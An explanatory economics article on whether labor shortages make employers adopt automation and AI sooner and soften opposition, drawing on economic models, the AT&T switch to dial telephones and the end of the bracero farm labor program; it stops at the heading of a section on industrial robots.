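# Labor shortages and automation: does AI reach short-staffed occupations first, and does that reduce opposition?

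## How a labor shortage can lead to automation

Automation happens when a machine or computer program takes over a task from a worker. Economists have long suspected that it comes soonest where workers are scarce, because employers who cannot hire, or can hire only at a high wage, have more reason to buy a machine. Employers and governments now apply this idea to robots and artificial intelligence (AI), most often in trucking, nursing and elder care. They usually add that a machine harms no worker if it takes jobs that employers cannot fill, so nobody has reason to oppose it. This is the shortage argument. Carioli, Czarnitzki and Fernández (2026), in *Evidence on the Adoption of Artificial Intelligence*, quote a typical example from a Forbes columnist, who wrote in 2023 that the latest AI tool was "much less likely to steal someone's job than to help fill roles".

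The argument's economic claim is that employers automate short-staffed occupations first. Its political claim is that a shortage, or talk of one, reduces resistance from unions and the public. Either claim could be true without the other. For example, dockers could oppose a crane even in a port that cannot find enough dockers, and typists could accept word processors even when typists are plentiful.

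The economic claim that AI arrives "first" where workers are scarce can refer to firms or to occupations. Among firms that employ the same kind of worker, those with unfilled posts may automate before those with full staffs. Whether AI reaches short-staffed occupations first is a separate question, which requires comparing different kinds of worker, such as nurses and bookkeepers. Carioli and colleagues studied firms, and found that German companies that had failed to fill posts as planned in 2017 were more likely to take up AI afterwards. This could be true even if AI reached the occupations with the worst shortages last.

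### What counts as a shortage

A labor shortage exists when employers want more workers at the going pay and conditions than are willing to take the jobs. Barnow, Trutko and Piatak (2013), in *How Do We Know Occupational Labor Shortages Exist?*, add that the gap must last and is specific to a place and time. Suppose a city's hospitals want 1,000 nursing aides at $20 an hour, but only 800 people will work for that wage, leaving a shortage of 200. If 900 people will work for $23 and the hospitals want only 900 aides at that wage, raising pay to $23 ends the shortage, partly by attracting workers and partly by reducing the number of aides the hospitals want.

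Employers often say "shortage" when they mean something milder. *Can occupational labor shortages be identified using available data?* (Veneri 1999) describes firms that get used to a certain caliber of applicant while labor is plentiful, then complain of a shortage when applicants thin out, even though they have filled the job with a qualified person. Others use the word for a gap between the number of workers there are and the number society ought to have, as when a government wants smaller classes and therefore more teachers. That gap can exist with no vacancies. If the state pays too little for care, care homes may hire everyone they can afford and still leave old people without help.

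No single statistic is enough to identify a shortage, so analysts look for several signs at once. Barnow and colleagues put most weight on increases in the number of unfilled posts and in the time employers need to fill them. But the US Bureau of Labor Statistics did not publish vacancies by occupation, so the best sign was missing for most of the jobs that people argued about. Low unemployment in the occupation is another sign, but it is flawed because American statisticians classify unemployed people by their last job. An unemployed programmer who last worked as a supermarket cashier while looking for programming work is counted as a cashier. A third sign is pay. If employers are competing for too few people, wages in the occupation should rise faster than inflation and faster than wages in comparable occupations.

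Turnover, the share of a workforce that leaves and must be replaced in a year, is the sign most likely to mislead. Imagine two employers with 100 posts each, both of whom need four weeks to find a replacement. If one loses a tenth of its workers in a year, it has on average less than one empty post. If the other loses all of them once a year, it has about eight. Applicants are no scarcer for the second employer, but its job advertisements never come down. (Whether truck drivers are really scarce turns largely on this point.)

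Veneri, an economist at the Bureau, looked for labor shortages in statistics from the American boom of the 1990s. She searched for occupations in which, between 1992 and 1997, employment grew at least 50 percent faster than average, wages rose at least 30 percent faster than average, and unemployment was at least 30 percent below average. She called these cut-offs somewhat arbitrary. Seven of 68 occupations met all three. One of them, special education teaching, fit the pattern of a shortage well: employment grew by 43.8 percent, weekly earnings rose by 24 percent against 13 percent for all workers, and unemployment averaged 1.6 percent. She could find no reports of a shortage in the other six, which included airline pilots and purchasing agents, and most occupations with reported shortages did not meet her criteria.

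### Shortages in which pay does not rise

Many economists doubt claims of a labor shortage when wages are flat. In the textbook account, employers who cannot find enough workers raise pay until they can, so a lasting shortage with flat pay looks like an unwillingness to pay the market wage. The US market for pharmacists came close to following this account. Barnow and colleagues report that grocery stores began adding pharmacies and existing pharmacies stayed open much longer, which left jobs unfilled. Wages rose, and demand for pharmacists then fell.

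Arrow and Capron (1959) gave the classic reply in *Dynamic Shortages and Price Rises*, using American engineers and scientists as their case. Wages move towards the level that would end a shortage, but slowly. Firms need time to notice that their salaries no longer attract people and to agree on new ones, and workers need time to hear of better offers and act on them. If demand keeps growing in the meantime, the wage needed to end the shortage also keeps rising, and actual wages lag behind it. Arrow and Capron called the result a dynamic shortage.

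Arrow (1958), in *Price-Quantity Adjustments in Multiple Markets with Rising Demands*, worked out the mathematics for many linked markets, and the case of a single market gives the idea. Let X be the number of unfilled posts. Employers raise the wage by k dollars a year for each unfilled post. Each extra dollar of pay closes the gap by m posts, and growing demand opens it by e posts a year. The gap then changes at the rate

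e − k · m · X

and settles where that rate is zero, at X = e / (k · m). Put in numbers: demand grows by 1,000 posts a year, a dollar on the wage closes the gap by 1,000 posts, and employers add 50 cents a year for every 1,000 posts they cannot fill. The gap grows until it reaches 2,000 posts and stays there. At that point pay is rising by a dollar a year, exactly enough to absorb the growth in demand and never enough to catch up. Employers who reacted twice as fast would halve the gap to 1,000, but pay would still rise by a dollar a year.

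Wages that adjust slowly can explain a shortage that lasts for years, but not one in which pay stays flat, since in Arrow's account an unfilled post always pushes the wage up. Something else must then be holding pay in place. School districts often pay every teacher on one scale, whatever the subject, and so lose mathematics graduates to banks. Public insurers decide much of what American home care agencies can afford to pay. Employers also sometimes hold pay down themselves because, as Veneri points out, a firm that offers more to new hires may have to offer more to everyone or face resentment from its longest-serving staff.

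Hiring a few more workers can cost an employer far more than their wages if everyone else's pay must rise too. For example, an employer has 50 workers at $20 an hour and needs 5 more, who will come only for $22. If all 55 must then get $22, payroll rises by $210 an hour, or $42 for each new worker. The employer might therefore leave the jobs empty and call it a shortage, or might be willing to pay far more than the posted wage, per worker replaced, for a machine that does the work of five.

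### When a firm buys the machine

Barnow and colleagues list ways employers respond when they cannot hire, including advertising more, using more overtime, lowering entry requirements, raising pay and turning work away. They also list replacing labor with machinery, but warn that this may take several years. Employers generally try the cheapest remedy first, according to Veneri, and a new machine is rarely the cheapest.

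Acemoglu and Restrepo (2021), in *Demographics and Automation*, give a rule for when it becomes so. They treat production as a set of tasks, each of which either a worker or a machine can do, up to a limit that the state of technology fixes; beyond it, only workers can do the task. Write W for the hourly wage, A for the worker's productivity relative to the machine, and P for the price of renting the machine for an hour. The firm automates a task if

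W / A > P

and if the task lies within the machine's reach. W / A is the effective cost of labor, the wage bill for as much work as the machine does in an hour.

Suppose a worker produces 1.5 times as much per hour as a machine (A = 1.5), and the machine rents for $22 an hour. At a wage of $30, the effective cost of labor is $20 ($30 / 1.5), so the firm keeps the worker. At $36 it is $24, so the firm uses the machine. The firm switches once the wage passes $33. When firms automate because labor has become scarce or expensive, economists call it induced automation. A lower machine price can have the same effect without a shortage. If the rental price fell to $18, the firm would replace the worker even at a wage of $30. If the machine cannot do the task, the firm will not adopt it at any wage.

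Under this rule, a shortage can favor automation even when hourly rates don't change, because an unfilled post also costs money. Suppose the wage stays at $30, but an unpopular night shift is unfilled for a quarter of the year and colleagues cover it at an overtime rate of $45. An hour of night work then costs $33.75 on average. Its effective cost is $22.50, which is 50 cents more than the machine's.

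In *Automation, Bargaining Power, and Labor Market Fluctuations*, Leduc and Liu (2023) build a model of the whole labor market in which firms can automate vacant jobs. Each firm with a vacancy learns how much automating the job would cost. If the gain from automating, beyond the value of keeping the vacancy open, exceeds that cost, the firm withdraws the vacancy and automates the job. Otherwise, it keeps looking for a worker. Workers who know that the firm could automate cannot bargain as hard, so this option holds pay down, especially in booms, when the threat is strongest. Leduc and Liu fitted the model to American data and estimated that without this threat, labor market tightness (the number of vacancies relative to the number of people looking for work) would fluctuate 36 percent less relative to wages. This estimate depends on the model, but they also found that when computing equipment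 got cheaper, wages fell more in industries open to automation. If they are right, the prospect of automation partly explains why pay can stay flat when there are many vacancies, so flat pay is a poor reason to dismiss a shortage.

Fornino and Manera (2019), in *Automation and the Future of Work*, show that a firm may keep workers who cost more than robots if its business is unpredictable, changing its number of machines is expensive, and it can hire and fire quickly. In their model, firms keep using labor because it is flexible. A labor shortage removes part of that flexibility by making it hard to hire quickly, which gives firms another reason to automate.

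Under this rule, short-staffed firms can also automate before other firms even when short-staffed occupations do not go first. In an example with invented figures, bookkeepers earn $24 an hour, every bookkeeping post is filled, and a program works as fast as they do. Care aides earn $18 an hour and work twice as fast as the best machine. One care home is fully staffed. Another has to buy a third of its hours from an agency at $42 an hour, which raises its average labor cost to $26 an hour. The program and the care machine both start at $30 an hour, and their prices fall together towards zero.

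| Employer | Hourly cost of a worker | Worker's output relative to the machine (A) | Machine price at which the employer switches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bookkeeping office, fully staffed | $24 | 1 | $24 |
| Care home, short of staff | $26 | 2 | $13 |
| Care home, fully staffed | $18 | 2 | $9 |

The short-staffed care home automates well before its neighbor, which fits the firm-level version of the claim. But bookkeeping, which has no labor shortage, is automated before care work at either home. The order of occupations here depends on A, how good the machine is at the work, and a shortage would have to be very expensive to make up for a large difference in A. This matters for care in particular because machines may be bad at the physical and personal tasks that employers struggle to staff.

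### When scarcity holds technology back

The discussion so far applies to machines that already exist, but a shortage may also affect whether new ones are developed. The idea goes back at least to the British economist John Hicks, who wrote in 1932 that a change in relative prices spurs invention directed to "economizing the use of a factor which has become relatively expensive". The historian H. J. Habakkuk argued in 1962 that nineteenth-century American manufacturers mechanized faster than British ones because labor was scarcer in America. Robert Allen has since made a similar case about the Industrial Revolution, arguing that the spinning jenny spread quickly in Britain, where wages were high, and slowly in France and India, where it saved less money.

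Acemoglu (2010), in *When Does Labor Scarcity Encourage Innovation?*, reviews this tradition and notes that standard growth models imply the opposite. In those models, a new technology makes workers more productive, so an inventor has a smaller market for it when there are fewer workers to use it.

Acemoglu shows that labor scarcity can encourage or discourage innovation, depending on how better technology affects labor's marginal product, the extra output that one more worker adds. He calls a technology strongly labor saving if improving it lowers labor's marginal product, and strongly labor complementary if improving it raises labor's marginal product. Scarcity encourages innovation in the first case and discourages it in the second. To see why, let θ be how advanced the technology is, L the supply of labor, G(L, θ) the output that matters to the developer, and C(θ) the cost of development.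 The developer improves the technology until the next improvement adds as much to C as it adds to G. If the technology does workers' jobs for them, an improvement adds more to G when there are fewer workers, so the developer goes further. If the technology is a tool that workers use, an improvement adds less to G when there are fewer workers, so the developer stops sooner. Formally, the result depends on the sign of ∂²G/∂L∂θ, the effect of better technology on labor's marginal product, which is negative in the first case and positive in the second.

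He gives a small numerical example of the labor-saving case, in which θ measures how far technology has moved tasks from workers to capital. With employment at 1/64 (the units are arbitrary), the wage is 4 and θ is 3/4. A minimum wage of 5 then cuts employment to 1/125, and θ rises to 4/5. Applying his wage formula with θ held at 3/4 gives a wage of 6.25 at that lower level of employment. The change in technology induced by scarcity therefore eliminated more than half of the raise workers would have received if technology had not changed.

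Acemoglu writes that machines that take over tasks naturally tend to be labor-saving, though even this depends on the details of the model. His theorem does not imply that shortages speed up technology in general. He shows that scarcity can speed up progress in some industries and slow it in others, and he allows that the machines of the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries may have been labor-saving while today's are not. In his 2021 model with Restrepo, more expensive labor always leads to more automation, but the model covers only technology that replaces workers in their tasks. Evidence from robots in aging countries broadly supports the model for that kind of technology.

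Carioli and colleagues note that a firm may adopt AI to replace scarce labor in some activities, or to let less qualified staff do work that used to need a specialist. They add that a shortage might also slow adoption, because putting AI to work takes people with technical skills, whom a firm that cannot hire may lack. By Acemoglu's reasoning, a shortage of nurses should make it more attractive to develop a system that replaces a nurse on some task, and might make it less attractive to develop an assistant sold per user.

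### From fewer workers to less opposition

A shortage could reduce opposition to automation by reducing the number of people who lose from it. Workers already in the occupation have the most to fear, but they keep their jobs if the machines fill vacant posts. Acemoglu and Restrepo's model is also somewhat reassuring about their pay. In the model, when aging makes workers scarce in a country and firms automate in response, wages never end up lower than before. The intuition is that firms automate because labor has become expensive, so they would have no reason to buy the machines if doing so pushed wages below their starting point.

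How far this protection goes depends on why the machine is profitable. In the night-shift example, a worker at $30 is cheaper than the machine, so the firm automates only the shift it cannot fill. Once the wage reaches $36, the machine is cheaper than every worker, and the firm has no reason to automate only the empty posts. A firm that buys its machine outright may also automate filled shifts, since every extra hour of use spreads the purchase cost further.

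Automation during a shortage can also hurt people who are easy to overlook. Those who would have joined the occupation later may find fewer openings, and no union represents them. Current workers keep their wage but may miss the raise that the shortage was about to bring. Acemoglu and Restrepo extend their model to several countries and find that technology developed in an aging country spreads to others, where it can lower both wages and employment because workers there are not scarce. Similarly, technology developed for a region that is short of drivers could have the same effect in a region that is not.

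Opposition could also fall because people find the shortage argument convincing, largely regardless of who loses from automation. In health care, for example, the argument shifts attention from firms cutting jobs to patients without nurses. It could persuade voters even where the shortage is doubtful, and it could fail with union members who have watched their employer leave posts empty rather than raise pay. Researchers can, in principle, separate the effect of the argument from the effect of real losses. If real losses drive opposition, it should rise and fall with layoffs, vacancies and wages in the occupation. To test the argument's effect, a survey experiment can give randomly chosen groups different accounts of the same machine and compare their answers, which should differ if the wording alone changes opposition.

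## Telephone exchanges and farms, 1919 to 1980

In 1919 the US telephone company AT&T began replacing switchboard operators with dial equipment, after its engineers warned of a shortage of qualified operators. In 1965 California's tomato growers rushed to buy harvesting machines, just after the US government stopped admitting the Mexican laborers who picked much of the crop. AT&T and the growers could both say that the machines did work they could not find people to do. Economists have since used company archives, census returns and farm surveys to work out how much labor shortages explain each change and who lost from it.

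### Why AT&T wanted fewer operators

Before dial telephones, callers asked an operator to connect them. In a large city this usually took two operators, one who took the request and another, at a different switchboard, who rang the person called. The first also timed the call and wrote the billing ticket. By the 1920s AT&T was the largest employer in the United States, and operators made up more than half of its workforce. Nearly all the operators were young, white, American-born women.

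Almon Strowger, an undertaker in Kansas City, invented a mechanical switch in 1889, allegedly because the local operator was married to a competitor and diverted his calls. A few small independent telephone companies bought his system, especially for rural exchanges where round-the-clock service was hard to provide. AT&T began experimenting with automatic switching in 1902 but for years found it no cheaper or better than operators. In 1917 its engineers recommended automatic switching for local calls in large cities, expecting to need 70 to 80 percent fewer operators. The company opened its first dial exchange in Norfolk, Virginia, in November 1919.

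Feigenbaum and Gross (2021, *Organizational and Economic Obstacles to Automation*) searched AT&T's archives for the company's reasons for automating. An internal history from 1937 lists three: manual service had become too complex, operators were hard to find, and their wages were rising. Complexity mattered most. A network with N subscribers has N × (N − 1) / 2 possible connections, so a town with 1,000 telephones has about half a million and a city with 45,000 has more than a billion. Operators in the city had to reach more switchboard positions, learn more exchange names and pass more calls to one another. The company therefore needed better operators, and more of them per call, as it grew.

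Operators were hard to find partly because of this growth. An AT&T memorandum of 1930 warned that at the current rate of expansion the company would soon need most of the young women in American cities. AT&T also narrowed its choice by seeking recent high school graduates who lived with their families and had good eyesight and a pleasant voice, and by hiring no Black operators until after 1940. Up to 40 percent of operators left each year and had to be replaced. By the definition used here, AT&T faced a shortage at the pay it offered and among the women it was willing to hire. Feigenbaum and Gross think a wider pool would only have delayed the problem.

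Feigenbaum and Gross found no evidence that scarce labor decided where the dial came first. They used newspaper reports and company records to date the first "cutover", the switch from operators to dial, in almost 3,000 cities. If scarce labor had been decisive, the dial should have come first to cities where young women were already likely to have jobs. But a city where the share of young women at work was ten percentage points higher was only about one point more likely to have dial service by 1940, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. Adoption depended instead on city size. Of the 50 largest cities, 98 percent had at least some dial service by 1940, compared with 31 percent of those ranked 101st to 500th and 7 percent of the rest. Before a cutover, young women's employment in a city was usually flat, while the share of them working as operators was climbing fast. The pressure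 came from AT&T's own demand for operators rather than from a generally tight labor market.

This is good evidence against the claim that automation arrives earliest where labor is short, at least when comparing cities. It is weaker evidence about why AT&T decided to automate at all. AT&T's engineers recommended the dial for large cities in general, and the regional Bell companies then decided whether and when to convert each exchange. If the engineers were worried about finding operators in general, a comparison between cities would not show it. The share of young women at work is also a rough measure of labor shortage, because it leaves out vacancies.

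Unions may have mattered too. In a later paper, *Answering the Call of Automation*, Feigenbaum and Gross (2024) found that cities whose operators had unionized by 1920 were about nine percentage points more likely to have dial service by 1940, after allowing for size, income and other differences. They doubt that this means much, because company-run unions had displaced the independent ones by the early 1920s and unionization was less strongly linked to the date of a city's cutover.

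### Why the change took until 1978

Dial equipment served 32 percent of Bell telephones in 1930 and 60 percent in 1940. The last manual exchange, on Santa Catalina Island off California, closed on June 4, 1978, almost 60 years after Norfolk got dial service and 89 years after Strowger invented the automatic switch. Adoption was slow even though the machine did one well-defined task and AT&T had plenty of capital and built its own equipment.

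Part of Feigenbaum and Gross's explanation is that AT&T had designed its whole business around operators. Customers asked for an exchange by name and then gave a four-digit number. They couldn't enter a name on a dial with ten numbered holes, so the company put letters next to the digits and had callers dial the first letters of the exchange's name. It also had to supply new telephones and directories, rewire or replace buildings, find other ways to bill calls and answer emergencies, and get regulators to approve new prices. Then it had to teach millions of people to dial, through newspapers, radio and demonstrations. Some customers resented doing the operator's work themselves.

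Their model shows why a company might leave a task to people even when a machine could do it more cheaply. Take two linked tasks, switching and billing. If people do both, or machines do both, the tasks fit together and the firm saves an amount β. A machine saves α / 2 on each task it takes over. Starting from a cost of 1, the cost of the pair is:

- people do both: 1 − β
- machines switch and people bill: 1 − α / 2
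- machines do both: 1 − α − β

Suppose α is 0.3 and β is 0.2. If people do both tasks, the cost is 0.80. Automating only the switching raises it to 0.85, because the firm loses more from the bad fit than it saves on operators. Automating both lowers it to 0.50, but the firm must buy two machines instead of one, and a business with dozens of linked tasks must change dozens of things at once. A company will do this only if the machines are good enough and the market is large enough to pay for them.

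The simple rule for adopting a machine, which compares its price with the cost of a worker doing the same task, therefore omits the cost of changing everything connected to that task. Scarce and expensive operators raised AT&T's cost of manual switching, but to replace it the company still had to rebuild everything connected to it.

Small towns were the last to get automatic exchanges because they saved the least from them. The cost of manual switching grew roughly with the square of the number of subscribers, so automating an exchange with a few hundred telephones saved very little. Over 40 percent of Americans still lived in rural areas in 1940. The Depression and wartime limits on copper caused further delays, but these were too brief to explain a transition that took decades. The transition was also slow outside the American monopoly. State-owned telephone services in Britain and Australia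 both opened their first automatic exchanges in 1912, but Britain closed its last manual exchange in 1976 and Australia in 1991.

### What happened to the operators

With annual turnover of 40 percent, a telephone company should have been able to automate an exchange without dismissing many operators. Preparing an exchange took two or three years. If the company stopped hiring, 100 operators would fall to 60 after one year and 36 after two, about as many as it might need after the cutover. Companies did use temporary operators in the final months. The shortage argument should be strongest in jobs like these, which most workers soon leave anyway.

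In the 2024 paper, Feigenbaum and Gross studied what happened to women who were operators when the machines arrived. Women usually changed their surname when they married, so census records alone were not enough to follow them. The economists used family trees that genealogists had built online to trace about 27,000 operators from one census to the next, ten years later. They compared these operators with working women of similar age and background from the same neighborhood, in cities that had switched to dial and cities that had not.

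Operators whose city switched to automatic exchanges were about 8 percentage points less likely to still be operators ten years later, roughly a third below the normal rate. Few had moved to other jobs in the telephone business or to private switchboards in hotels and offices. Operators over 25 did worst, and were 12 to 14 points less likely to still be operators and about 7 points less likely to be working at all. The effect on employment was smaller and less certain for younger women.

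Most operators left after a few years, but some had made a career of it, which the turnover averages don't show. In places that kept manual service, operators over 25 were about 40 percentage points more likely than comparable women to be working as operators a decade later, compared with 17 points for those aged 16 to 20. A company could shrink its workforce by not replacing teenagers who left, but when a city lost half its operators, there were also fewer jobs for the women who wanted to stay.

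Feigenbaum and Gross (2020), in an earlier version of *Answering the Call of Automation*, also found that among women still working a decade later, operators whose exchange had switched were about 11 percentage points more likely than their peers to have changed occupation or industry. The typical pay of the occupations they held had fallen by 5 percent, while the figure for operators in other cities had risen by 8 percent. These pay figures use each occupation's median earnings in 1940, because earlier censuses did not record pay, so they miss any pay cut within an occupation. The Women's Bureau of the US Department of Labor surveyed 78 operators in two cities who had lost their jobs. A year after the job losses, the telephone company had rehired 18 of them and 33 worked elsewhere, in jobs such as shop assistant, clerk and waitress. Many had been out of work for a time and earned less afterwards.

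Young women who had not yet started work fared better, although they lost far more openings. After a cutover to automatic switching, the number of young operators in a city dropped by 50 to 80 percent, and about 2 percent of jobs for young, white, American-born women vanished. Because so many women worked as operators at some point, automation may have closed off a first job to 10 or 15 percent of the generation most affected. Yet later groups of young women were as likely to be working as earlier ones, and no more likely to be married or in school.

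The young women whom telephone companies no longer hired found work elsewhere, mainly in offices and restaurants. In the earlier version of the paper, the share of working young women who were operators fell by 1.5 percentage points after a cutover, while the share in secretarial jobs rose by 0.5 points and the share in restaurants by 0.8. Secretarial work paid about as well as the switchboard. Restaurant work paid less, and the youngest women were the most likely to take it. Feigenbaum and Gross looked for other explanations, such as the spread of electricity or cars, and concluded that employers had found new uses for the labor of these women. Women had more trouble finding other work in manufacturing towns, where most jobs went to men. Employment did fall after cutovers in the cities that the Depression hit hardest.

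The effects on incumbents and entrants were thus almost the opposite of what we would expect from the shortage argument. The women already in the job suffered most of the lasting harm, although a machine that fills only vacancies should have spared them. Entrants mostly adapted, provided that the local economy was not in a slump.

### Public alarm in the 1930s

Local newspapers covered cutovers to dial service because people needed to know when to start dialing, and they often reported how many operators would lose their jobs. AT&T's regional companies asked chambers of commerce to help find work for those operators. Some companies raised customers' rates to pay for the equipment. Government reports followed, and then congressional hearings, where AT&T executives faced representatives of the operators' unions. At a hearing in 1940, Rose Sullivan warned that telephone service would be "thoroughly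 and completely mechanized" within a few years. This did happen, but almost four decades later than she predicted.

AT&T had adopted the dial partly because it could not find enough young women to work as operators during a boom. The fear of a shortage had faded by the 1930s, when millions of Americans were looking for work, but the share of Bell telephones with dial service still nearly doubled during the decade. The company had no reason to return to manual switching, because it was still too complicated for large cities and dial equipment had improved.

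Growth in the number of calls also softened the effect at first. The telephone industry employed about 135,000 operators in 1920 and 182,000 in 1930, even though a third of Bell telephones had switched to dial. The number then fell to 153,000 by 1940. A union could hardly have argued in 1925 that the occupation was disappearing, though an operator in a city that had just switched might have disagreed. The timing suggests that falling employment did more than the machine to bring the issue to Congress, but the Depression made every kind of job loss more alarming, and one company's history is not enough to separate the two effects.

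### How the United States created a farm labor shortage

The government deliberately created a labor shortage on American farms, whereas AT&T's had grown out of the company's own success. From 1942 to 1964, agreements with Mexico let American employers hire Mexican workers, known as braceros, for seasonal jobs, which in later years were almost all on farms. At its height in the mid-1950s, the program brought in more than 400,000 workers a year, usually for six weeks to six months. The Kennedy administration made braceros much more expensive in 1962 by raising the wage farmers had to pay them, and the Johnson administration ended the program on December 31, 1964. By 1964 the number of workers had already fallen below 200,000.

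Growers said they needed braceros because Americans would not do the work, while opponents wanted labor to become scarce so that farms would have to pay Americans more. President Kennedy called the bracero program's harm to American farm workers "clear and cumulative". A sociologist told Congress that legislators had tried to repeal "the law of supply and demand" by extending the program. Clemens, Lewis and Postel (2017), in *Immigration Restrictions as Active Labor Market Policy*, point out that neither side had good evidence. A 1959 government commission that condemned the program relied on anecdotes and ignored years of official wage data.

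Clemens and his colleagues collected the figures from archives, including two presidential libraries, and compared states. In six of them (Arkansas, Arizona, California, New Mexico, South Dakota and Texas), braceros made up more than a fifth of seasonal farm workers in 1955, and about a third on average. Some other states had a few braceros, and the rest had none. If ending the program raised wages, pay should have risen faster after 1964 in the six states, which lost the most workers.

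Ending the bracero program did not raise farm wages. Officials thought it had because wages rose everywhere in the mid-1960s, but they rose no faster in the states that had depended on braceros than in those that had used only a few, and more slowly than in states that had used none. American farm workers did not take the vacant jobs either. The gap in domestic seasonal employment between the states that had relied most on braceros and the others hardly changed. Employers did not simply switch to illegal labor, at least at first. Almost all braceros went home, and the Border Patrol caught only slightly more Mexican migrants in the years just after 1964 than before. Economists at the Department of Agriculture wrote two years later that neither growers nor the state employment service had managed to recruit people to replace the braceros.

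So farms lost a large part of their workforce, could not replace it, and still did not pay more than farms elsewhere. Clemens and colleagues explain this with a model in which growers can produce the same crop either with many workers per acre or with a machine and few workers. Suppose picking tomatoes by hand takes one worker for every 5 acres, and harvesting by machine takes one for every 20. A district with 1,000 acres and 125 workers picks 500 acres by hand, using 100 workers, and harvests 500 by machine, using 25. If 45 workers leave, the growers can still harvest every acre without outbidding one another for the remaining 80. They can pick 200 acres by hand with 40 workers and harvest 800 by machine with the other 40.

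While growers use both hand picking and the machine, the wage stays at the level where the two are equally profitable. If pickers asked for more, growers would move more land to the machine. A further loss of labor would raise wages only once growers had switched every acre to the machine, which happens at 50 workers in this example.

In a state where braceros were 30 percent of the workforce, the model also predicts that wages would have risen by about 12 percent if farms could change nothing, and by about 3 percent if they could buy more equipment of the kind they already used. The measured wage changes were small enough to rule out both predictions at conventional levels of confidence. However, the wage figures are averages for all hired farm labor in a state, so they could have missed a raise limited to the pickers of one crop.

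In these figures, American farm workers did not lose jobs to the machines, but they also did not get the raise that the end of the program was supposed to bring. Whether they lost out depends on whether one compares them with what they had in 1964 or with what they might have earned from a labor shortage if growers had had no machines.

### Crops with a machine and crops without

Tomato harvesting employed more braceros than any other activity. Machines that roughly doubled each harvest worker's output had been on sale since the late 1950s, but few growers bought them while braceros were available. When the program ended, California's growers mechanized at once. Ohio, the only other state with comparable records, had employed hardly any braceros, and its growers did not mechanize as quickly. This is the clearest example in either case of a shortage speeding up the adoption of a machine, although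 the two states could have differed for other reasons.

Cotton is a weaker example because most of the mechanization came before the labor shortage. Engineers had built workable mechanical pickers by the 1920s, but farmers could not use them widely until breeders developed taller plants whose bolls opened evenly, chemists found better weedkillers, and gins could handle the dirtier cotton. The share of upland cotton harvested by machine then rose from 8 percent in 1950 to 78 percent in 1964, while the bracero program was still running. Clemens and colleagues find that states cut back on machines when they had more braceros and adopted them faster after the program ended, so scarcity did speed up mechanization. But the earlier, larger change came as the machine improved and the crop was adapted to it, much as AT&T had to adapt its numbering.

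Sugar beet growers had mechanized the harvest by the early 1950s but still needed hand labor to thin and weed the young plants. About 40 percent of farms had machines for thinning and weeding when the bracero program ended. Shortly before then, the president of the sugar beet technologists' society told members that growers who relied on Mexican workers "must look elsewhere to get this work accomplished". States that had used more braceros mechanized faster, though the figures cover only one year after the program.

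Growers of asparagus, strawberries, lettuce, celery, cucumbers, citrus fruit and melons had no comparable machine to buy, and the shortage mostly reduced their crops. Production of asparagus, fresh strawberries, lettuce, celery and pickling cucumbers fell sharply and for years in the states that had relied on braceros, compared with other states. Citrus production had begun to fall after 1962, when braceros became more expensive. Tomato and cotton production dipped only briefly. Lettuce growers cut less selectively and packed with more machinery, but they still grew less.

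Two crops could therefore lose the same pickers in the same year, and one would mechanize while the other did not, depending on how much of the work a machine could already do. A crop with plentiful labor and a good machine, such as cotton in the 1950s, mechanized before a crop with a bad shortage and no machine. The same seems likely to hold for occupations, though crops are much easier to compare because they shared the same growers, workers and law.

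### Whether scarcity also produced new machines

The tomato harvester had already been invented by 1965, and growers could buy one. San (2020), in *Labor Supply and Directed Technical Change*, asked whether the loss of braceros also led people to invent more. He used a computer search of patent texts to identify the crop each invention was for, then compared inventions for crops that had relied heavily on braceros with inventions for crops that had not.

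Patents for the heavily affected crops rose sharply right after the program ended and were still higher more than fifteen years later. The rise was larger for tasks that took a lot of labor. Growers might have hired braceros for crops that were about to attract inventors anyway, so San used an instrumental variable, an outside influence that should affect patents only through the number of braceros. His instrument was how far the counties growing each crop were from Mexico and how many Mexicans had lived there in the past. The result was similar, as it was when he allowed for how closely each crop's technology resembled that of others.

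This fits Acemoglu's distinction between technology that replaces labor, which labor scarcity should encourage, and technology that makes workers more productive, which it may discourage. San gives the examples of a tomato harvester, which lets a farm grow the same crop with fewer people, and a new fertilizer, which raises the yield from the same land and workers. His test cannot show that scarcity led to more invention overall, because it compares crops with one another, and engineers who turned to tomatoes may have worked less on something else.

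San also concludes that if plentiful labor discourages people from inventing machines that replace it, then AI that puts many people out of work would make labor cheaper and so weaken the incentive to develop more AI of that kind. This would slow both the technology and the rise in unemployment. The conclusion depends on wages falling far enough to influence developers, and his evidence is about a sudden loss of workers rather than a surplus.

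Farm owners were not pleased with the change, even though they got new machines. Farm values fell more in counties that had relied on braceros, which suggests that owners had not expected the program to end and would have preferred to keep it. Landowners in the American South had reacted in much the same way a generation earlier. *When the Levee Breaks* (Hornbeck and Naidu, 2014) examines the Mississippi flood of 1927, after which many Black farm workers left the flooded counties for good. Landowners there went on to use more machinery than those in similar counties nearby, but they had tried to stop the workers from leaving. In both cases employers mechanized because they had lost cheap labor that they would have preferred to keep.

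### The lawsuit over the tomato harvester

If a labor shortage reduces opposition to a machine, it should have done so for the harvester. The government had sent the braceros home before most growers bought the harvester, so the machine could not have taken their jobs, and growers had failed to recruit Americans to replace them.

In 1979 a number of farm workers and the California Agrarian Action Project, which represented small farmers, sued the University of California, whose researchers had developed the harvester and a tomato tough enough to survive it. They claimed that the university had spent public money on research that helped large growers and took away the livelihoods of farm workers and small farmers. In 1987 a trial judge ruled that the university had to make sure it took proper account of small farmers when spending federal research money. The plaintiffs lost when an appeals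 court overturned that ruling in 1989, but by then the lawsuit had forced the university to defend its mechanization research in public for ten years.

By the time they sued, the labor market had changed again. Arrests of illegal migrants at the Mexican border stayed low for several years after 1964 and then rose steeply in the early 1970s, a sign that Mexican workers were coming north again without the program. The shortage that had led growers to buy the harvester had probably eased well before 1979, but growers were not going to return to picking those tomatoes by hand. The lack of pickers in 1965 was irrelevant to a farm worker looking for a harvest job in the late 1970s.

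Fifteen years passed between the end of the bracero program and the lawsuit, and about twenty between AT&T's first dial exchange and the hearing of 1940. Two cases cannot establish how long a shortage keeps opposition down, and the telephone companies had faced critical newspaper coverage long before 1940. But in both cases, employers responded to a labor shortage by buying machines that would last for decades, longer than the shortage itself. The lawsuit also raised the question of who should benefit from publicly funded research, which a shortage does not settle even while it lasts.

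## Industrial robots in aging countries, 1990 to 2020

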